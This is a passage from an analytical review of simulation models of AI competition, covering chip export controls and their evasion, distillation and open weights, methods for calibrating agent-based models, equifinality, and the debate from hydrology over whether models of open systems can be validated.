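| Output of an AI worker compared with a human | 1 to 16 times | About four times the hours and up to four times the efficiency |

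Sytsma drew values at random from these ranges for 4,000 simulated histories. In about half of them, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, while in about a fifth the lead faded.

These shares depend heavily on the range for the technology lead. A positive value means that the lead reinforces itself, which makes the blocs diverge whatever the other values are. Since every value between −0.30 and +0.50 is equally likely, about five eighths of the histories diverge for this reason alone. These histories account for 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps. When the value is negative, the lead tends to fade, and only about one history in twenty produces such a gap.

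The upper limit of 0.50 is partly a guess. Sytsma took estimates of how much AI could speed up software research, then assumed that half of the software progress matters for overall technology and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after the follower copies the leader. If only a tenth remained, the limit would be about 0.2 and fewer histories would diverge. The percentages are best read as Sytsma presents them, as patterns in an idealised model rather than precise forecasts.

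Sytsma also tested a package of tight controls on advanced chips and limits on the leader's supply chains, applied once the leader's income reached five times the follower's. At medium strength, the package prevented a hundredfold gap in 6 per cent of cases where the technology lead reinforces itself and in 68 per cent of the other cases, of which there were only about 80. The model represents the package as a set of assumed changes, such as a 20 per cent cut in μ. The contrast between the two groups is informative because it follows from how the loops work, but the percentages depend on how much a real chip control would change μ and the other parameters.

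### How computing power and capability spread

The RAND model includes every way of catching up in the rates at which leads fade. A government that blocks one route would need to know how much the follower relies on it and how easily the follower could switch to another.

The most direct route is to buy chips. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, defined by performance thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the rules depend on someone being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when it passes through a third country, and stop buyers from renting equivalent chips or combining weaker ones. The controls don't provide a way to do any of this.

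Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, described how Chinese companies got around the early controls by stockpiling chips before new rules took effect, buying them from resellers or through subsidiaries, and renting them from cloud companies. The companies also made better use of the chips they could buy legally. Tencent, for example, trained a leading open model on the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. The H20 had about three quarters of the performance of the restricted H100, but more memory than the common version of the H100. Gupta and colleagues concluded that controls on hardware are futile. Their evidence shows that companies evaded the controls and that software partly compensated for weaker chips, but it doesn't show what Tencent could have built with unrestricted access to chips.

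A supplier can withdraw access to cloud computing or a finished model, unlike chips it has already sold. In June 2026, the US government ordered a leading American developer to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). A simulation should therefore allow rented capability to disappear overnight, while purchased chips become outdated gradually.

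Efficiency gains reduce the computing power or money needed for a given result. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) modelled this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. In the model, hardware determines how much computing power a developer gets for its money, and algorithms determine how much performance it gets from that computing power. An improvement in either has an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which lets each developer achieve more on the same budget. Followers can therefore reach what used to be the frontier while the leader stays ahead.

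Pilz and colleagues cite historical figures that show how much it matters who benefits from efficiency gains. Computing power per dollar doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computing power needed for one image recognition task every nine months. If the leader spends ten times as much as the follower and both benefit from both improvements, the follower matches the leader's starting performance in 1.8 years. If the leader keeps its algorithms secret and the follower benefits only from cheaper hardware, this takes 6.6 years. Pilz and colleagues observed that developers had become more secretive and that the largest ones were increasing their spending faster than others. Followers catch up more easily where extra performance stops being useful, as it did in reading handwritten digits.

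Some developers publish their model's weights, the learned numbers it runs on, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. Chip controls may slow the training of future models, but as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes, they cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and planned to release its weights later that month. Woodward and Rogoyski report a joint British and American test on a simulated corporate network, in which Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 attack steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The spread of weights therefore brought followers closer to the leading developers, but they remained behind.

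Openness can also change how fast developers choose to race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three competing labs take 18 months to get through a period of rapid AI progress, or 69 months if they follow a common rule on research. They also slow to the coordinated pace if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, because none can get ahead. Publishing weights after a delay does not have the same effect, since the leader keeps its methods and its head start.

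A follower can also train a model on the outputs of a rival's model, a technique called distillation. Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, analyse a market with one established company and one that copies it this way. The copier's quality is q − c/nᵗ, where n is the amount of output it buys, q is a ceiling below the original's quality, c measures how inefficient its training is, and t is between 0 and 1. With q = 90, c = 50 and t = 0.5, 100 units of output give a quality of 85, and 10,000 units give only 89.5. In this model, distillation lets a company get close to the frontier cheaply but never pass it.

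The assumed ceiling fits a company that learns only from its rival's outputs, but a company that combines distillation with its own research could exceed it. Sen and colleagues also find that a large enough penalty always deters distillation if the original company can detect it reliably. However, users may then lose out, because the original company can charge monopoly prices.

Distillation became a source of conflict between American and Chinese developers in 2026. Sen and colleagues recount that the American developer Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its model Claude on an industrial scale. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) reported that China's growing use of the technique could undercut American limits on chip sales, because its developers can draw on the capabilities of their American rivals. A model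 of chip controls is therefore sensitive to how heavily Chinese developers rely on distillation. If it accounts for most of their progress, a chip shortage would slow them less than a model without distillation would suggest, because their progress depends largely on the leader's. The shortage should hurt them more if they are catching up mainly through their own research.

### Few agent-based models of the spread

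An agent-based model would suit this problem because followers can switch routes. A company that can't buy chips might rent them, and one that loses its cloud account might rely more on distillation. A single fading rate can't represent those choices. Very few agent-based models represent anything similar, and none of those described here simulates competing AI developers as they buy chips, rent computing power, copy techniques and release weights.

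A paper with "agent" in its title may not contain an agent-based model. The "multi-agent" simulation of China and the United States in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) consists of equations for each country's total output. Its AI agents are a quantity that grows by a fixed number each year. China starts with 149.5 million, a figure based on Qian and Liu's estimate of how many people use generative AI at work. The agents make no decisions, and no company in the model responds to another.

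Other models cover part of the process. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) follows innovations as they spread through a network and finds cycles of boom and bust when diffusion or investment is high, but its network links technological products rather than developers. *From Individual to Social Imitation* (2026) simulates separate firms that search for solutions and copy others, though it states that it does not represent the AI industry. In its simulations, firms that copy blindly from a wider community never do better than those that copy a single firm, because they still can't tell whether a technique will fit with the rest of what they do. If AI developers face the same difficulty, a published method won't help every follower equally, although most models of diffusion assume it does.

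*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses language models to play governments and chip companies debating the American export controls of October 2022. The prompts mention later events, including a Chinese chip from August 2023, so the runs replay known history rather than predict it. In a separate proof of concept from 2026, language models play four AI companies that buy computing power from national pools. None of the seven actions available to the companies transfers chips, weights or techniques between them.

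*From Topology to Trajectory* (2026) probably comes closest to modeling the hardware itself. It simulates a semiconductor supply chain in which each company has an inventory, a cash flow, a compliance score and an exposure to risk, and trouble at one company spreads to others. It doesn't model what AI developers do with the chips. Its data are synthetic because real companies keep their supply-chain data confidential.

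## Calibration, and why several models can fit the same facts

Most of the models described so far use assumed parameter values. Estimating these values from observations instead is harder for a simulation than for an equation.

### Fitting a model by running it

Statisticians usually fit a model using its likelihood, the probability that the model would produce the observed data given particular parameter values. An agent-based model can produce the same data through an enormous number of sequences of decisions, and computing the likelihood requires summing the probabilities of all of them. *Large Population Models* (Chopra, 2025) describes this likelihood as typically intractable. Modelers can still run the model and compare its output with the observed data.

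In an invented example, two developers each release a new AI model in any month with probability a. If the rival released one the month before, the probability rises to a + b, so b measures how strongly developers react to each other. Suppose each developer released a model in 25 per cent of all months over five years, and in 40 per cent of the months that followed a rival's release.

The method of simulated moments finds the values of a and b that come closest to these figures:

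1. Choose some statistics (the "moments") that summarise the data, at least as many as there are parameters.
2. Pick trial values for the parameters, run the simulation many times and average the same statistics over the runs.
3. Square the gap between each simulated statistic and the observed one, divide it by the variance of that statistic, and add up the results.
4. Change the trial values and repeat until this total stops falling.

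Five trials give the following results:

| a | b | Release rate | Release rate after a rival's release | Distance from the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.8 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 7.3 |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.6 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 4.4 |

The best fit is a = 0.20 and b = 0.20. Dividing by the variance matters because one statistic is more reliable than the other. The overall release rate comes from 120 months (60 for each developer), while the rate after a rival's release comes from only about 30, so a gap of the same size in the second rate counts about a fifth as much. For the same reason, the data barely rule out the top row, in which developers ignore each other, because it misses the observed 40 per cent by only about 1.7 standard errors.

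If the modeller had used only the overall release rate, every pair of values with a = 0.25(1 − b) would have fitted perfectly. Much of the skill in calibration is therefore choosing statistics that respond differently to different parameters.

Approximate Bayesian computation produces a range of plausible values instead of a single best one:

1. Draw a parameter value from a prior distribution, which expresses what seemed plausible before seeing the data.
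2. Run the simulation once with that value.
3. Keep the value if the simulated statistics fall within a chosen tolerance of the observed ones, and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat until there are enough kept values to show how closely the data pin the parameter down.

A modeller could use this to estimate the setback risk in Han and colleagues' race. Suppose that ten developers skipped precautions and two of them suffered a setback. A modeller who draws risks uniformly from 0 to 1, and keeps only those that produce exactly two setbacks in a simulated run, will keep about one draw in eleven. The kept values average 0.25, and nine tenths of them lie between 0.08 and 0.47. Accepting runs with one or three setbacks as well triples the number of draws kept, but raises the standard deviation of the kept values from 0.12 to 0.14. In a case this simple, the likelihood is easy to write down and gives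 the same answer as exact matching. In a large simulation with several statistics, exact matches almost never occur, so the modeller has to accept near matches, which makes the estimate less accurate.

Both methods need many runs. In Chopra's benchmark, calibrating a conventional model of New York's 8.4 million residents takes 100,000 hours of computing. His own design takes 20 minutes, partly because the program can calculate which way to adjust each parameter instead of relying on trial and error. Models of AI competition have far fewer agents, so calibrating them is usually limited by data rather than computing time.

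### Keeping some data back

The release model has two parameters, and the modeller fitted it to two statistics. It could have matched almost any pair of figures, including figures from an industry that works differently, so its perfect fit is no evidence that the model is right.

Testing the model requires a statistic that was not used to fit it. One candidate is how often both developers release in the same month. In this model they react only to the previous month, so the expected frequency is the release rate squared, about 6 per cent, or four months in sixty. If the records show ten such months, the model fails despite its perfect fit, perhaps because both developers time their launches around the same trade events.

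The modeller can add the events and refit the model, but the ten months will then have helped shape it, so only fresh data can test the new version. The same happens less visibly when a modeller tries several versions and keeps the one whose curves look most like the known history. That history has influenced the choice even though no parameter was formally fitted to it.

If the record were long, modelers could fit the model to the earlier years and test it on the later ones. But intense rivalry in AI has lasted perhaps four years, among a handful of companies. Holding back one year leaves little data to fit the model to, and a failure in that year could mean either that the model was wrong or that the industry had changed. Modelers could instead hold back one developer, but developers react to each other, so the data on the rest partly reflect the behavior of the one left out.

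### What anyone has measured

Hardware is the best-documented part of the competition. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates the computing power that five leading developers use. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the unit is the equivalent of one Nvidia H100 chip:

| Developer | Median estimate, end of 2025 | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
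| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The intervals for the top two overlap so much that a modeller can't be sure which was ahead. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips between frontier AI and other uses.

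Estimates also depend on the method. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of its computing fleet, which rose from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 a year later. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts these figures into chips and compares the result with an estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending. The two methods agree closely for the end of 2025, but for the end of 2024 the spending method gives 506,000 H100 equivalents and the power method 384,000. A modeller calibrating growth would therefore find that OpenAI's computing capacity multiplied by 4.5 in 2025 using the power method and by 3.2 using the spending method.

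The gap between companies is even less certain. Epoch's main figure for Anthropic starts from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for investors. The memo puts Anthropic's power capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips and growth late in the year could each explain some of the difference. OpenAI's advantage is about 1.3-fold by power capacity and 2.4-fold by spending, and this difference matters in a model where the leader's advantage drives the race.

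Epoch AI's sales data put global AI compute above 15 million H100 equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The data combine earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' estimates (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*). To work out who owns the chips, Epoch AI relies heavily on analysts' public research, and it warns that its figures are no substitute for their proprietary research.

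Training compute, the amount of calculation used to produce a model, has a longer record. Sevilla and colleagues found in 2022 that it had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, a figure quoted in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). That trend covers many models, but for a single recent model, outsiders often have to infer the amount from the hardware and the length of the training run. Training compute also understates the cost of competing. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

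Figures on spending used to come mainly from press reports, which Epoch treats as accurate to within about 20 per cent in Anthropic's case. In October 2026, Anthropic filed a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites the filing for a rise in the company's quarterly spending on computing and infrastructure from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in a year. Serving paying customers accounted for at most 38 per cent of its compute spending in 2025 and 27 per cent in the first half of 2026. The rest covers research, internal use and free users together, so the filing does not show how much went to research alone.

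Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists exact release dates alongside capability scores, which are less certain. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, was released on 18 November 2025 and has a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. However, a developer may finish a model some time before releasing it. Gan notes that Anthropic reports having delayed releases so that safety measures could keep up. A modeller who treats release dates as completion dates will underestimate how quickly such a developer builds models.

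The data on safety are much thinner. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades companies on their practices. The grades depend on the experts' judgement and on what companies choose to disclose. They have no unit, so a modeller cannot convert them into a share of the budget or a probability of disaster.

One developer, Anthropic, has published such a share. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate of 6 per cent for 13 to 20 July 2026. The estimate covers only one week and relies on best-effort labels. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds Anthropic's caveat that safety research generally needs less computing power than training frontier models, so the figure does not directly measure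 effort. Using 6 per cent as the developer's safety share in a race model would probably understate the share of effort it puts into safety. None of these sources gives a share of staff. OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to one kind of safety research over four years, but the promise does not show how much compute it actually used.

Better measurement inside an AI company may not help modellers outside it. Anthropic presents its figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* as a way for outsiders to follow AI development, and plans to have independent evaluators monitor them. METR, an outside evaluator, had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of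 the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

### Gan's calibrated models

Gan's papers from November 2026 come closest to a numerical calibration of the race. In their shared framework, a developer divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers during a takeoff period, which runs from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts. Danger rises with capability, while safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger.

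Many of the numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75 per cent | AI Futures Project |
| Chance of catastrophe if a government caps the risk | 40 per cent | AI Futures Project |
| Time a foreign rival would need to catch up | 12 months | AI Futures Project |
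| Growth of computing power | Doubles every 6 months | Assumed, and compared with Anthropic's spending |
| Shares for research, safety and customers | 50, 5 and 45 per cent | Assumed, and compared with company figures |
| Speed of research at the end of the period | 10 times the start | Assumed |
| Danger removed by a month of safety research | 8.3 per cent | Fitted |

The last row shows how the fitting works. A 75 per cent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, because 1 − e^(−1.386) = 0.75, and a 40 per cent chance corresponds to 0.511. Gan treats the government's cap as a 12-month pause during which safety research continues. Subtracting 0.018 from 0.511 for the danger during the pause itself leaves 0.493. Twelve months of research must then reduce the hazard from 1.386 to that level, which requires a cut of 8.3 per cent a month. The productivity of safety research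 therefore follows arithmetically from two forecasts and an assumption about the pause. Gan states that the numbers are not estimates and that matching the target does not validate the danger functions.

The table's 5 per cent is also less comparable with the company figure, Anthropic's 6 per cent, than it looks, because the first is a share of all computing power and the second is a share of research compute. Research and safety together take 55 per cent of computing power in Gan's scenario, and 6 per cent of that is only 3.3 per cent of the total.

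How much this matters varies from result to result. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* asks whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research. The answer is the same whether the chance of catastrophe, the most speculative input, is 75 or 25 per cent, but it depends on the share of compute that research already uses. If that share is above 64 per cent, the extra compute should come from research, even if customers could use all the compute that research no longer needs once the period ends. If the share is below 42 per cent, the extra compute should come from customers, even if they could use none of what research no longer needs. Estimates of research's share of OpenAI's compute spending are on either side of 64 per cent, at about three quarters in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic's figure of at least 73 per cent in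 early 2026 includes internal use and free users, so the share for research alone could be above or below 64 per cent. A better measurement of research's share would help settle where the extra compute should come from.

It would not fully settle whether research pays off, because that also depends on how quickly customers' benefit from extra service tails off. Gan assumes that four times the service is worth twice as much. If sixteen times the service were worth only twice as much, research should pay off regardless of how much service customers can use. Short-run price data suggest that the benefit tails off even faster, but long-run demand may behave differently.

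In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a regulator promises both to cap the monthly danger and to delay development by no more than a year. Without safety knowledge, the final AI system would be about 57 times too dangerous. Building enough of that knowledge takes 17.2 months at the fitted productivity if all computing power is devoted to safety. The deadline allows 30 months, so the regulator cannot keep both promises if the true productivity is below 17.2/30, or 57 per cent, of the fitted value. Changing the 75 per cent does not affect this ratio, because Gan's cap changes in proportion. However, nobody has measured the productivity on which the ratio is based.

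The forecasts matter most in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, in which three labs race through the takeoff period in 18 months. Gan sets the strength of the contest for the prize so that each lab puts half its computing power into research, then asks how much of the extra risk from racing is due to the contest. The answer depends on whether one removes the contest before or after the danger that each lab imposes on the others. Averaged over the two orders, the contest's share is 65 per cent when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, but 44 per cent when that chance is 25 per cent. In the second case, the contest contributes less than the danger the labs impose on one another.

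The model cannot be fitted for some inputs. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes labs settle on the assumed speed of 50 per cent. Published median forecasts for the length of this period run from 9 to 18 months, so the model cannot fit a good part of that range. The fit also fails when the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 per cent. Gan reads these cases as a failure to reproduce the assumed speed rather than as evidence that the contest has stopped mattering, and the labs still race when the contest is held at its original strength. The assumed 50 per cent might be wrong. Reporting where the fit fails is more useful than reporting only the baseline, because other researchers can then see which forecasts the model cannot accommodate.

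Another of Gan's papers, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), is about mutual restraint between countries, which lasts only while each has time to respond to a secret advance by the other.

### One observation, two pieces of advice

The labs' choice in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* depends on how much a month's lead improves a lab's chance of winning (κ) and what share of the industry's value the prize makes up (π). Observing how fast three labs race reveals only the product πκ. Gan sets π to 0.50 and obtains κ = 0.075, but π = 0.75 with κ = 0.05 would fit equally well, as would π = 0.25 with κ = 0.15.

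The choice between these versions matters once conditions change. Suppose that two of the three labs merge. In the original race, a lab accepts another month of delay only if that cuts the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Gan's formula implies that after the merger the required cut would be 0.050 with the baseline values, 0.046 with the larger prize and 0.055 with the smaller one. Labs go slower when the required cut is smaller, so three versions that were indistinguishable before the merger give different predictions of its effect.

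The hydrologist Keith Beven popularized the term equifinality for cases where different parameter values or model structures fit the same observations equally well. He found it in river models, where many combinations of soil and flow parameters reproduce a recorded flood about equally well. He proposed keeping every version that fits acceptably and reporting the spread of their predictions, instead of choosing one version.

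In the merger example, the versions disagree only about the size of an effect. In Han and colleagues' short race, they disagree about what to do. Suppose that skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, and that an observer sees every developer skipping them. A setback risk of 0.2 fits this observation, and so does a risk of 0.6. Counting only the prize, average earnings per round are:

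| | Risk of 0.2 | Risk of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer, safe rival | 50 | 50 |
| Safe developer, unsafe rival | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer, safe rival | 120 | 60 |
| Unsafe developer, unsafe rival | 60 | 30 |

In both columns, a developer earns more by cutting corners, whichever kind of rival it faces, so cutting corners spreads. This benefits the developers as a group if the risk is below 0.33 and harms them if it is above (the threshold is derived in the section on race models). At a risk of 0.2, enforcing precautions would lower everyone's earnings from 60 to 50, and Han and colleagues advise against it. At 0.6, it would raise them from 30 to 50, and they recommend it.

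More observations of corner-cutting, however precise, would not help distinguish the two cases, because they differ in how often developers that skip precautions suffer setbacks. If two of ten such developers had setbacks, the approximate Bayesian calculation above would put 77 per cent of the kept values below 0.33, where the advice is not to regulate, so even ten observations would leave some doubt. If six had setbacks, only 4 per cent of the kept values would be below 0.33.

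Ten cases would also be hard to find. A setback in this model wipes out everything a developer has gained, and the frontier has had only a few developers. Near misses are more common, but using them requires assuming a ratio of near misses to real setbacks, which is another unmeasured parameter. The observer would also need to measure how much faster developers become when they skip precautions. If they become only 1.2 times as fast, the threshold falls to 0.17, and a risk of 0.2 would justify regulation.

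A regulator who can't wait for the data can at least compare the two mistakes. Each developer loses 10 per round if the regulator enforces precautions when the risk is 0.2, and 20 per round if it fails to enforce them when the risk is 0.6. If these were the only two possible levels of risk, enforcing precautions would be the better choice whenever the regulator gave the higher one a probability of more than one third. Harm to people outside the industry would lower that threshold.

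### Wrong parameters or wrong structure

When a model fails to match the data, its parameter values may be wrong, or its structure may be wrong, in which case no reasonable values would make it fit. The two problems are easy to confuse because a modeller can often make a bad structure fit by giving a parameter an unrealistic value.

Suppose an observer sees every developer in a short race taking precautions. If developers imitate one another, Han and colleagues' model implies that the setback risk is above 0.78. If they calculate their best reply, the industry can stay safe at any risk above 0.67. An observer who assumes the wrong decision rule will still find a risk value that fits, and will then use a mistaken estimate in later analysis.

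*Model Capacity Frontier* (Zhao, Li and Shirado, 2026) proposes measuring how closely a model's structure can fit its targets at best before attributing a poor fit to its parameter values. The modeller first sets a permitted range for each parameter, using evidence independent of the fit. The modeller then runs the model with many combinations of values within those ranges and records how far each combination's results are from several targets. The frontier consists of the combinations that no other combination beats on every target.

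For example, the data for the release model had a release rate of 25 per cent, and both developers released together in 17 per cent of months (ten out of sixty). In the model, the second figure is always the square of the first. With a release rate of 25 per cent, the model misses the second target by 10 percentage points. With a rate of 41 per cent, it hits the second target but misses the first by 16 points. With a rate of 33 per cent, it misses the first by 8 points and the second by 6. All three results lie on the frontier, but none is close to both targets. Searching for better values of a and b won't help, so the modeller has to change how the simulated developers behave.

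Zhao and colleagues tested the approach on a crowd, which is far easier to observe than AI companies. They simulated about 12,300 people leaving a university graduation ceremony and compared the results with video from 2025 and 2026. The targets were how many people were in an area over time, where they stood and which way they walked. Using a language model to make the simulated people's decisions improved the match on walking direction but worsened it on the other two targets. A redesigned version improved the match on counts over time and recovered the accuracy of the positions, while keeping much of the gain in direction. Comparing only one hand-picked setting of each version could have led to almost any conclusion about which was better.

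Several signs suggest a structural problem but don't prove it: the best settings lie at the edge of a permitted range, an error barely changes whatever the settings, or the simulated people have no way to do what the real ones did. The frontier is also an estimate. Trying too few combinations of settings makes a structure look worse than it is, and running each combination too few times makes it look better, because some score well by chance. Both years of video went into the scores, so a good score isn't a test on unseen data.

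In models of AI competition, the main obstacle would be setting the permitted range for each parameter. Zhao and colleagues could use earlier research on pedestrians to limit average walking speed to between 1.0 and 1.6 metres per second. No comparable research limits the setback risk, which Han and colleagues varied from 0 to 1. A model structure that may use any value can hardly fail, so its frontier would be weak evidence that the structure is right.

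### Fixing the baseline before testing a rule

A modeller can also go wrong by adjusting the simulation while testing a policy in it. If a fine has no effect in the first version, the modeller might decide that customers were too loyal or the race too short, and change those settings until the fine works. Each change may be defensible, but together they make the model produce the conclusion it was supposed to test.

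Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, rule this out by working in a set order. They calibrate a baseline simulation without any of the rules they want to test, then freeze it. Before testing a rule, they record which outcome it should change and in which direction. They then run the simulation with and without the rule, keeping everything else the same, and repeat this with different language models and wordings. If they later find a bug, they have to reopen the calibration and rerun the affected baselines.

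The baseline must leave the outcome room to rise or fall, but it doesn't have to show the pattern under study. Han and colleagues' short race with a setback risk of 0.6 would be an unsuitable baseline because nearly all developers in it already skip precautions. A policy that encouraged corner-cutting would therefore appear harmless. To compare policies, a modeller would need a baseline in which some developers take precautions and others don't.

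Liu and colleagues tried 23 rules in four simulated settings, including residential segregation and contributions to a shared fund. For 12 of them, the 90 per cent interval for the effect lay entirely in the predicted direction. Some results depended on phrasing. For example, wordings of a rule about disliking inequality that were meant to be equivalent moved contributions in opposite directions. In a simulated AI race, a company's instruction, such as "avoid falling behind", would need to be tested in several equivalent wordings before anyone attributed the result to competition.

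Freezing the baseline prevents a modeller from tuning the simulated world to suit a policy, but it doesn't make that world accurate. Liu and colleagues limit their causal claims to the simulated settings and recommend the method for screening explanations before testing them on people or observational data. Freezing the baseline also doesn't resolve equifinality, where different models fit the same facts. A modeller could freeze one baseline with a setback risk of 0.2 and another with 0.6, follow the procedure correctly in both, and reach opposite conclusions about whether enforcing precautions helps.

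## Whether a model of an open system can be validated

Regulators usually want to use a model of AI competition to learn about conditions that have not occurred yet, such as a merger or a new licensing rule. Governments wanted the same from hydrologists decades earlier, when they asked how far water tables would fall under future pumping or whether buried nuclear waste would leak. Some hydrologists concluded that nobody can validate a model used in this way.

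### The argument from open systems

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that it is impossible to verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. By verifying a model they mean showing that it is true. They approve of checking a program against a formula, but call this bench-marking. Their argument runs as follows:

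1. Nobody can prove a statement about the world unless the system it describes is closed, meaning that nothing left out of the statement can affect the outcome.
2. Natural systems are open. Modellers know the inputs incompletely, average away fine detail, and rely on measurements that contain assumptions of their own.
3. When a prediction fails, the modeller often can't tell whether the main hypothesis is wrong or one of the extra assumptions needed to run the model.
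4. When a prediction succeeds, the model may still be wrong, because another model could give the same output (equifinality) or two errors could cancel out.
5. A model that fits the past may still forecast badly, because small errors can grow over longer periods and the system itself can change.

They use the promise "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper" to show why a successful prediction proves so little. If the writer is at home revising the paper, it isn't necessarily raining, since she may have stayed in on a fine day. Nor was the promise necessarily false if she is out on a rainy day, because she may have left after a death in the family.

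Oreskes and colleagues conclude that observations can only confirm a model, which means making it more probable. Confirmation increases with the number and variety of matching observations. They see models mainly as guides to further study that can show, for example, where more data would help most.

They accept that much of this applies to all of science, since nobody can verify a scientific hypothesis of any kind. The logic alone is therefore no reason to trust a model of an AI race less than a theory of the tides. The two differ in how open the system is and how far the forecast departs from observed conditions. Both are problems for a model of AI competition, because an export ban, a lawsuit or a new training method can change the competition within months, and policymakers mostly ask about rules that no one has tried.

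### A groundwater forecast that failed

Konikow (1986), in *Predictive accuracy of a ground-water model*, checked a model's forecast for two river basins in central Arizona. The modeller had calibrated the model with data from 1923 to 1964 and used it to predict how water levels would change over the next ten years. Konikow compared the predictions with measurements from 77 wells. On average, the model predicted that water levels would fall 73 feet more than they did, and the errors had a standard deviation of 47 feet.

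The modeller had assumed the wrong amount of pumping, which was enough to explain the average error in the model's water levels. But the largest errors in water level did not occur where the assumed pumping was most wrong. Konikow suspected other faults, such as treating a three-dimensional aquifer as two-dimensional or ignoring the sinking of the land.

Such checks are called postaudits. USGS's *Sustainability of Ground-Water Resources* describes another postaudit, of a 1965 forecast for the Blue River basin in Nebraska. The model used too low a pumping figure and still predicted too large a fall in water levels. Correcting that figure would presumably have made the forecast worse, because one error was partly offsetting another. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five postaudits in which no model had predicted the future accurately.

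Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992) concluded in *Ground-water models cannot be validated* that such models are hypotheses, which people can test and invalidate but never prove. They wanted hydrologists to stop using the word "validation". The US Geological Survey told its staff to adopt their terminology, though its *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04* (1993) added that changing the term would not change how much confidence a model deserved.

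Other hydrologists disagreed. Ghislain de Marsily and colleagues pointed out that groundwater models rest on the conservation of mass and on Darcy's law, a well-tested relation between pressure and flow (recounted in Andréassian, 2023, *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models*). They argued that only the parameters and the layout of the rock are in doubt, and that testing the model on data not used to calibrate it can increase confidence in those.

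This defence is much weaker for AI competition. Budget shares have to add up to one, and a chip in one data centre can't also be in another, but no tested law describes how a company reacts when a rival pulls ahead. Modellers don't even agree on whether developers imitate one another or calculate their best move.

### Accurate enough for a stated purpose

Rykiel replies to Oreskes and colleagues that validation never meant proof. In his account, a modeller must specify the model's purpose, the criteria it must meet, and the context in which it should work. The model is valid if it meets the criteria in that context. For example, a model of plant life on Mount Saint Helens may leave out eruptions, but then people can validate it only for years without one. Rykiel suggested, as a starting convention for ecology, that a model's most important outputs should fall within the 95 per cent confidence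 interval of the data 75 per cent of the time.

Rykiel also doubts that new words would help, because the dictionary gives "confirm" as a synonym of "validate" and the public could misread either. Bredehoeft and Konikow (1993), in *Ground-water models*, had worried that the public hears "valid" as "correct", whatever caveats the modeller adds. Rykiel would rather explain the technical meaning, though he concedes that modellers should give general audiences a measure of performance instead of simply declaring a model valid.

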